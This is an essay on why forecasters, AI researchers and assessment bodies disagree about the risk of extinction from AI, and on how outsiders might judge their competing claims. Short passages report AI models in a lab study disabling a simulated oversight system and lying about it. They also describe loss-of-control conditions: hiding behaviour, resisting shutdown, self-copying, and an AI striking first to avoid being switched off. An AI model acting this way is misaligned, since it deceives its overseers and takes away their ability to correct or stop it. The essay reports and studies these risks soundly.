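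The pattern of extreme long-range forecasts also has a more innocent explanation. Someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive around 2050 should give a high risk for 2100 and a low one for 2024. The theory also needs to explain why the superforecasters did not change their forecasts, and the evidence about worried participants does not help explain this.

Some participants blamed the format. By the time superforecasters and experts exchanged views, they had been working for months and many were tired. They argued in written comments, mostly under anonymous usernames, and one participant later wished there had been calls to discuss disagreements in depth. A reader of the announcement noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

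According to Hadshar, the teams argued mainly about when advanced AI would arrive and whether it could kill everyone. Participants with low estimates thought that the logistics would be extremely hard, that an AI would gain little from hunting down people in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Participants with high estimates suggested that an AI could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons. They argued that it might attack first to avoid being shut down, and that it might need to succeed only once.

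Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain little of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or had transformed the economy just as deeply. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. The specialists' estimate was still six times as high, and the gap had grown from about 1.8 to 5 percentage points. These figures cover only those who answered the later survey, including just over 20 AI specialists.

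The two groups agreed more about what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent such disasters. People who put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% evidently did not think the risk safe to ignore. Asked how to spend $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, the superforecasters ended up giving slightly more priority to nuclear weapons than to AI.

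Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates themselves. Among the top fifth of AI specialists on this measure, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, against 3% for all AI specialists. This could mean that better judges of evidence worry less, but the top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters also did better on this measure because they predicted each other's forecasts well. They are a small group who have often discussed forecasts together, so skill at predicting their views is weak evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

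### An eight-week argument between 22 people

Readers of the tournament's results suspected that it had not tested the arguments fairly. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the case for extinction from AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too short to absorb it. The institute had already run a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023 that helps test this suspicion. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

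For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose two groups of 11 people. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and argued their case well. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them.

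The sceptics questioned AI risk experts and read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive for humanity. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

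The main forecast was the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which machines rule a large and prosperous human population would not count, although it would count as disempowerment in the AI Impacts surveys.

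| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Outside events caused much of even the small shift among the concerned participants. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began, and politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk more seriously. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited this change in attitudes as the reason. Excluding one who corrected a typing error, five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs.

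Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out at least one point. The concerned group had begun its own summary with the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. The omission may matter a good deal, because this claim makes survival the outcome that needs explaining, whereas most sceptics started from the assumption that extinction needs explaining.

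### How much the near future could settle

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly events that could happen by 2030 and would change someone's estimate. An event that would move an estimate one way must, if it fails to happen, move it the other way. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If the event would lower the estimate to 6.2%, its absence has to raise it to 29.7%, because the two must average out to the present estimate:

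0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

At least half of the participants in each group had a question roughly as informative as this. But the two groups' best questions were usually different, so an answer that matters to one group may not change the other's views. The concerned participants wanted to know how research on controlling AI would go. The sceptics wanted to see whether anyone developed new lethal technologies, or whether an AI tried to gain power in a harmful way.

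One of the best questions for bringing the sides together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if this happened, and the concerned group would worry less if it didn't. For a typical pair from opposite sides, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%. Many measures of AI ability and near-term economic growth seemed even less useful.

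This result partly reflects how hard it is to find such questions. A single event in the next few years could settle the dispute only if people who disagreed about the risk also disagreed strongly about that event or what it meant. For the related paper *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters and produced another 75 questions intended to be informative about AI risk.

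The two groups were closer about the distant future. The median sceptic saw a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100. For the next thousand years, they put the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy at 30% and 40%. But the sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the concerned participants expected this in 2045.

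Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to assumptions that go beyond AI. The sceptics believed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of humans had led to the extinction of many large mammals, and feared that a more intelligent AI would do the same to us. Both starting points have some merit. Long arguments about the future often fail at some step, but anyone warning of an unprecedented event has to rely on argument.

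The study had 11 people on each side, all selected because they disagreed, so it cannot show how common either view is. It is better evidence about persuasion, because the sceptics still put the risk at about one in 800 after eighty hours on the subject, far more than most people will ever spend.

### Scoring the short-term AI forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, including four about AI tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

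| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less about how soon powerful AI will arrive, but it is weaker support for the specialists' estimates of extinction risk. When the superforecasters assumed that AI would match human labour by 2070, their median estimate of that risk rose only to 1%. A superforecaster who now accepts that AI is improving faster than expected could therefore move to about 1% without contradiction, still well below the specialists.

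The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that specialists and superforecasters performed about equally well over all 38 questions. Climate specialists were further off than superforecasters about how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

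The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found no significant correlation between short-term accuracy and concern about long-term risk. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%.

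The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel of experts who make repeated forecasts about AI. *Introducing LEAP* describes a question about three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that events had most closely matched the rapid scenario. The institute first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, and corrected the wording after readers objected.

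An expert who is certain that the panel will split 23% to 77% has an expected share of 23% but sees no chance of a majority choosing the rapid scenario. The experts also had to choose among the three scenarios and could not reject them all. The result therefore roughly indicates that most of the panel did not expect the rapid scenario, but it does not show how dangerous they thought any of the scenarios would be.

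### Do the least worried experts know the least?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether AI experts who dismiss the risk are unfamiliar with research on it. The survey had 111 respondents and a response rate of about 10%. Most respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that also supported the survey.

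Field found that 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This is a mild statement, and many who agreed with it were not very worried. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. Respondents were almost evenly divided on whether AI that is better at science than the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about.

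Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. One term was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. An AI that runs a warehouse and one that designs medicines would both do worse if someone switched them off, and both could probably do better with more computers. If the idea is right, an AI could resist human control even if nobody gave it a hostile goal.

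According to the paper's summary, only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the main arguments for worrying about AI. The detailed results show that this figure is too low, because it includes only those who knew the idea well or fairly well. About 16% more knew a little about it. Still, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and among academics this share was 70%.

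Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated. Field describes the relationship between knowledge and concern as strong, but the correlation between these two answers was only −0.23, so knowledge accounted for about 5% of the variation in views. Differences were larger on more specific questions. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

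The ten or so safety researchers could have produced most of the weak correlation. Their agreement that the risks are overstated was about 1.7 points lower than the other respondents' on a five-point scale. If they also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher, which seems plausible, a rough calculation gives a correlation of about −0.18, even if knowledge made no difference among the other 100 respondents.

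Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the arguments than from disagreement. If so, teaching people the arguments should make them more worried. In a small experiment to test this, survey respondents read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention extinction. The warnings had no clear effect, but only 87 people got past the readings, and five minutes of reading does not make someone familiar with a subject.

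The adversarial collaboration tested the same idea more thoroughly. Its 11 sceptics studied the case for concern for weeks but barely changed their estimates, and none ended above 2%. The organisers had picked them for their low estimates and good arguments, so they may have been unusually hard to persuade. Still, if ignorance were the main reason for low estimates, at least some of them should have raised theirs substantially.

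Concern could also lead people to study AI safety. People who fear extinction may make a career in the field, while those who think it unlikely have little reason to learn the field's vocabulary. This probably explains much of the difference between safety researchers and everyone else, though the researchers may also have learned something worrying from their work. A third possibility is that some people take long theoretical arguments more seriously, which makes them more worried and more likely to read about the subject. Asking PhD students to estimate the risk before they choose a specialty, and again a few years later, would help to separate these explanations.

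Knowing the vocabulary may also matter less than Field implies. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control. This is close to the instrumental convergence thesis, so many respondents must have accepted the idea without knowing its name. Others had reasons for rejecting the whole picture. One wrote that "the current approach does not lead to general AI at all", an objection that someone who knew the literature could also make.

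### The divide between AI companies and universities

Interviews can show why experts give such answers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked for leading AI companies, four had done so before and nine were academics. The interviewers asked about AI that helps to build better AI, and about an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI develops the next one faster until people are no longer needed. They did not ask for probabilities of extinction.

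Estimates of extinction risk often depend partly on whether AI will improve itself very quickly, which would leave people less time to notice and correct a dangerous system. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, often because it would speed up all the others. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of AI improving itself.

They disagreed about how hard it would be to get there. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path through gradual improvements to existing systems. Academics more often saw major obstacles. Both optimists and sceptics often distinguished between carrying out experiments and knowing which ones are worth doing. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce a truly original idea, partly because even human experts struggle to recognise one in advance.

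Company researchers said they often discussed these scenarios at work and that their leaders encouraged this. Some thought that academics had not seen how quickly AI was improving inside the companies. Academics said that, after decades of failed promises about AI, academia had a culture of showing expertise by criticising. One said that a researcher who raised such scenarios risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If many academics fear such ridicule, they may be more worried than they admit.

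Company researchers also face pressure, because their employers need investors to believe that AI will become enormously powerful. Several interviewees said that people who already believe this tend to leave universities for the companies. Either this self-selection or better information inside the companies could produce the divide, and the interviews are not enough to determine which does. Company researchers do have information that outsiders lack, but it is mostly about how fast AI is improving. Seeing the latest model early may not help much in predicting whether a much more capable AI would turn against people.

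The sample is also too small and too selective to measure opinion. Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They looked for dissenters, but most AI researchers have never written about the topic. The divide may not extend to the wider industry. In Field's earlier survey, industry respondents were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, but there were only about 18 of them, and not all were from leading companies.

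### How the choice of experts changes the answer

Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI can range from a fraction of 1% to 25%, depending on which experts one asks. The choice of experts hardly matters for GM food, judging by Pew's survey of AAAS members.

| Group | Year | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI specialists | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
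| Published AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 5% |
| AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |

The safety leaders were 59 people who answered a survey in February 2026, before an invitation-only summit on threats to humanity's survival. Their estimates averaged 34% and ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%, so even this group was far from a consensus.

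The groups' answers differ partly because they were asked different questions. The safety leaders' question included disempowerment and did not specify AI as the cause. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Others counted an outcome as disempowerment only if the future no longer reflected human values. The survey of safety leaders also took place more than three years after the tournament, and AI had improved a great deal in between.

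But selection alone could produce a median as high as 25%. Suppose 900 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 2% and the other 100 put it at 25%. If half of the worried researchers and 1% of the others go into AI safety, the field will have 50 people who say 25% and nine who say 2%. Its median will be 25%, while the median of all 1,000 is 2%, even though nobody changed their estimate after working on safety. A field whose members all began at 2% and moved to 25% after studying the evidence would have the same median.

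Other ways of choosing experts have their own biases. Superforecasters have a record of good judgement, but mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within two years. Researchers who publish on machine learning understand the technology, but many have thought little about how it could cause a catastrophe. Staff at the leading companies see new systems first and have a financial interest in their success. Excluding everyone who has chosen to work on AI risk would remove much of the bias towards worry, but it would also exclude most of the people who have studied the question in detail.

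## Joint statements and assessment reports on AI risk

Anyone who relies on surveys has to decide which experts count. On GM food and radiation, official bodies such as the National Academies committee on GM crops and UNSCEAR have largely made that choice. AI has had comparable bodies only since 2023. Their members agree that present safeguards are inadequate and that evidence on the worst risks is limited, but they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

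### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, governments at the Bletchley Park summit in England agreed to support a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, chaired it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and 96 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), had more than 100 contributors and focused more narrowly on risks from the most capable systems.

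A team of just over 30 people writes the report. Outside specialists review early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior advisers, to reviewers from industry and civil society, and to a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers decide which comments to accept, so no government or company can veto a sentence. The report does not recommend policies. The United States had a nominee on the panel for the first edition but is not among the countries listed for the second.

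The contributors hold very different views. Senior advisers to both editions include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have long warned about extinction. They also include Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take the AI Impacts survey, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who thinks estimates of extinction risk have no sound basis. None of them had to endorse the text, so the number of contributors does not measure agreement with any particular sentence.

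The experts behind the first edition wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) attributes much of the disagreement to different expectations about how fast AI will advance, what society will do to limit the risks and how well that will work. Part of the dispute is therefore about how people will respond to the risks. Two researchers might agree that a certain AI would be dangerous without supervision, but one might put the chance of extinction at 1% and the other at 30% because only the first expects governments to step in.

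### How the report describes loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it would be impossible or extremely costly. They call this "a risk with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". They write that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others find them implausible because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

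Their section on loss of control gives no probability and does not estimate how many experts are on each side. They cite six works for the first view and four for the second, but these counts don't show whether the doubters are a twentieth of the field or half of it. UNSCEAR also refused to project deaths from low doses of radiation, but cancer statistics at least show that the number cannot be very large, whereas no comparable evidence sets an upper limit on the risk from AI.

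The authors give more detail on what would have to happen first. An AI would need the ability to hide its behaviour, carry out long plans and resist attempts to stop it. It would also need a tendency to use those abilities against people's wishes, either because someone directed it to or because training had given it unintended goals. People would also have to deploy it somewhere it had the opportunity to do so, for example with access to large amounts of cloud computing. These conditions are a little like the branches of a reactor event tree, but the authors don't assign probabilities to them.

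Researchers can test some of these conditions. In one laboratory study, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. In other tests, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Bengio and colleagues concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities that loss of control would require.

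That conclusion rested on evidence published before December 2025, and such evidence dates quickly. One study found that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, AI could complete tasks three to eight times as long a year later. The statement that long-term autonomous operation "is not yet feasible" should therefore not be quoted as a description of AI at the end of 2026, although this growth doesn't show that AI can now escape human control.

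### The UN scientific panel

The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025. In February 2026 it appointed 40 members from a list recommended by the Secretary-General, according to the United Nations. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (Desmarais, 2026, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*). Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. Its mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement, and military AI is outside that mandate.

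The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published on 1 July, presents the panel's first findings. A full report is due in 2027. The panel describes the text as "a broad consensus among its members", though no member had to endorse every point. The report is probably the closest equivalent on AI to the National Academies' statement on GM food.

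The agreed claims are much weaker than that statement. The panel wrote that the gap between AI's abilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which someone could accept whether they put the risk at 0.1% or 50%. The panel was more specific about safeguards, finding that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking and that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". Its members include researchers from the United States, China and Russia, so this finding doesn't reflect only one country's worries.

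The co-chairs were blunter when they spoke for themselves. At the launch, Ressa said that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high (United Nations, 2026). Her remark is not evidence that the panel reached a consensus on extinction.

The UN panel is also only partly independent of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio leads both, and at least four other panel members contributed to one or both editions of the earlier report, which the panel cites. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between groups with no members in common.

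### The AAAI survey of 2025

A learned society can also survey researchers and publish how their opinions divide, as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) did in a 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. This is a larger majority than the 65% of AAAS members who favoured more nuclear plants, but it was a forecast, and AI has changed a great deal since the survey.

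AI has progressed faster than many specialists expected. In a 2025 survey reported in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Up to 10,000 AI agents worked on it together, according to Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

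Whether this counts against the 76% depends partly on what those respondents meant by scaling current methods. Bengio and colleagues report that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from further training after the initial stage and from letting models compute for longer before answering. A respondent who had only larger models in mind could argue that developers needed something new. This defence seems weak, since the newer techniques still use more computing power on broadly the same kind of model.

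The respondents' doubt is weaker than it was in 2025, but solving a mathematics problem does not demonstrate general intelligence. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman accepts that many of the new AI proofs are correct but doubts that AI can invent new theories. The survey result was also never evidence of safety, because someone can doubt that present methods will lead to general intelligence and still expect another method to succeed, or think that a less general AI could be dangerous enough.

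### What a signature shows

The best-known statement on AI risk is a 22-word sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, including Hinton and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Critics called it hype and pointed to harms AI was already causing, such as biased algorithms and exploited workers.

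The sentence contains no probability, so its signatories did not have to agree on one. Many of the tournament superforecasters could have signed it without contradicting themselves. Their median estimate of the risk was well below 1%, but they still gave AI the largest share of extra money for preventing disasters.

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies. They wrote that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research, and warned of a real risk that AI would advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow such progress. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or mention extinction.

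In their comments, the signatories gave quite different reasons for signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" towards an intelligence explosion. Christian Ryan of Anthropic wrote about liberty and prosperity. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted it widely known that companies might need to coordinate. A signature shows that a person was willing to support the text in public, but not how dangerous they think AI is or which part of the text persuaded them.

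The share of employees who signed also cannot be calculated without knowing how many could have. The 1,171 signatories would be about 23% of 5,000 employees but less than 6% of 20,000. Even if the total were known, employees who did not sign could not be counted as opponents, because some may not have seen the statement and others may have disliked its wording or worried about their jobs. The same problem affects the 300 signatures against a consensus on GM food.

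The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Even without a total, this refutes the claim that only outsiders and junior staff worry about losing control of AI.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. He had spent about three years in AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic. In posts quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he said that AI developers sincerely think their work could wipe out humanity this decade. He also said that executives tone down their language for the press and express fear in private.

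Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

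Others in the field supported them. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" (*AI doomsday fears mount as researchers warn of existential risks*). Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee the same week.

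These people made different claims. Coxon described what his colleagues believe could happen by 2030 and gave no probability. Hubinger's "we" referred to colleagues, but the 10% was his personal estimate and covered ten years. Christiano was writing about loss of control, which he thought could kill most people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* set Hubinger's figure beside Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% for extinction and Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

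Hubinger's estimate is also far above the survey results. If the risk were the same every year, his 10% over a decade would be about 1% a year. That is about 20 times the annual risk implied by the AI Impacts median of 5% within 100 years (about 0.05%), even though the median includes severe disempowerment. Hubinger presumably expects the danger to be concentrated in the next few years, so the gap would shrink over a longer period. But his figure is not typical of published AI researchers, at least as of 2023.

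Constantin reported that a senior Pentagon official rejected the warning as a "doom loop". The phrase suggests alarm that feeds on itself, and the criticism has some merit. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within days, and each endorsement made further news. Several of the people who endorsed it work together and have probably discussed the subject for years, so their endorsements are not separate assessments. A defence official can also reasonably ask what would happen if the United States slowed down and a rival did not, and an estimate of extinction risk does not settle that question. But these points do not show that the risk is small, and colleagues may agree because they have seen the same worrying results.

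An anonymous survey of everyone at the main AI companies would show whether Coxon and Marks described their colleagues accurately, but not whether those colleagues are right. Unlike with a list of signatures, the number of people asked would be known.

### The objection that the numbers lack data

*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) called Hubinger's 10% "a hunch with a percent sign". Shendruk argued that the chance of dying in a plane crash can be calculated from a century of records, whereas AI has never caused an extinction and there is no agreed method for estimating the probability that it will. Averaging many guesses doesn't help if none of them is based on data. She quoted Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters of extinction have no special knowledge or models that make their hunches more credible than anyone else's.

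Rasmussen's team had failure rates for pumps and valves and still claimed too much precision. Hubinger has nothing as solid, which is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also points out that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and that people use "doom" for different outcomes.

But the lack of data undermines an estimate of 0.01% as much as one of 10%, and it is not evidence of safety. Hubinger's claim that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence does not depend on his 10% estimate, and it fits the UN panel's finding that reliable methods are lacking. It is arguably the more important claim, because outsiders can ask Anthropic to produce a plan and judge it.

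Shendruk also argues that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, such as scammers using fake videos of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. A government with limited time might well deal with fraud first. This argument is about priorities, and it would hold even if the extinction estimates were sound.

Klainerman instead doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen. He accepts that existing systems can improve parts of their own software, but says none has come close to sustaining the process without human help. He compares this with attempts to create life from ordinary chemicals, in which biologists, after 70 years, can make many of the components but can't get them to sustain one another.

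This objection is more useful than the complaint about data because evidence could disprove it. If AI began making major advances in AI research with no human direction, Klainerman would have to reconsider. The employees who signed the July statement thought their companies might be close to automating such research, and they can see work that he cannot. His argument also doesn't address some dangers. An AI that people had improved step by step could still deceive them or copy itself without inventing a new science.

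### Interests on both sides

Coxon resigned weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, in an offering that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios. Some people therefore took the warnings as marketing, reasoning that a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his stock would have vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation, though Hubinger still worked there. But telling the public that your employer has no plan for controlling its future product is unlikely to help sell shares, and it invites regulation. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed banning superintelligence.

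Owning company stock gives employees a reason both to exaggerate how powerful AI will become and to play down any danger that might lead a government to halt development. Executives who ask for a coordinated slowdown may sincerely fear a race, but limits on every company could also protect today's leading companies from newcomers.

Giving up money is good evidence that people are sincere, but weaker evidence that they are right. The biologists who paused their own experiments in 1974 also acted against their immediate interests, but the harm they feared did not appear.

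Researchers outside the companies have interests too. Safety researchers need funders to take the risk seriously. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI designed not to pursue goals of its own, and he and his co-authors list that approach among the promising ways to reduce the risk of losing control. His project becomes more attractive if people think ordinary AI agents are dangerous. Readers should know about these interests, though they don't make the report wrong, and its many reviewers are some protection against bias.

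Critics of extinction warnings may also benefit from their position. Researchers who study bias or labour conditions compete with safety researchers for attention and grants. Researchers who have spent their careers on a different approach to AI have a professional reason to hope that scaling fails, which may have influenced some answers to the AAAI survey. Narayanan and Kapoor are well known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, and changing their minds would harm them professionally. The Pentagon wants powerful AI for its own use. Klainerman is defending the place of human mathematicians, though he concedes more to AI than one would expect from someone with that interest.

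## Whether to defer to experts who disagree

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence that could help a novice choose between experts who contradict each other: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, what well-placed judges think of them, their interests and biases, and how often they have been right before. A novice can find out who pays a researcher, for example, without being able to follow the research. Most of this evidence supports deferring to experts on GM food and on how many people nuclear power has killed. It does not clearly favour either side on extinction from AI, but that is no reason to assume the risk is negligible.

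### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Experts' arguments are of limited use to novices, who usually can't check the premises or tell how well they support the conclusion. Goldman thought a novice could still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. He called this a delicate test, because skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are. Degrees, prizes and posts show that other experts approved of someone, but this helps little when experts on both sides have such credentials.

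Experts' interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect, because every expert the novice consults will have it.

Goldman thinks past accuracy may be the best evidence of which experts to trust. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether the astronomers were right. Experts who pass many such tests earn trust from people who don't understand their methods. AI researchers have made forecasts that outsiders can check, but these are about what AI can do, and someone who predicts AI's exam scores well may still be a poor judge of the risk of extinction.

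Goldman is wary of simply counting experts. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Once one expert has endorsed a claim, a second endorsement is further evidence only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a novice starts at 50%, and each expert has an 80% chance of endorsing the claim if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. One endorsement raises the novice's probability to 80%. A second, independent endorsement raises it to 94%, but if the second expert merely copies the first, the probability stays at 80%.

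Not all philosophers think novices should try to pick the right expert. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that novices have little hope of settling the issue themselves, but argues for also abandoning his problem of how novices can choose between experts. In some disputes, then, the reasonable response may be to remain in doubt.

### Miller's conditions for trusting a consensus

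Experts can be wrong even when nearly all of them agree. Boaz Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) gives the example of stomach ulcers, which medical scientists blamed on excess acid for about 30 years from the mid-1950s. Supporters of the rival theory, that bacteria caused ulcers, had lower status. Accepted physiology suggested that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach, and drug companies had little reason to replace a lifetime of antacids with one course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium to challenge the consensus, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

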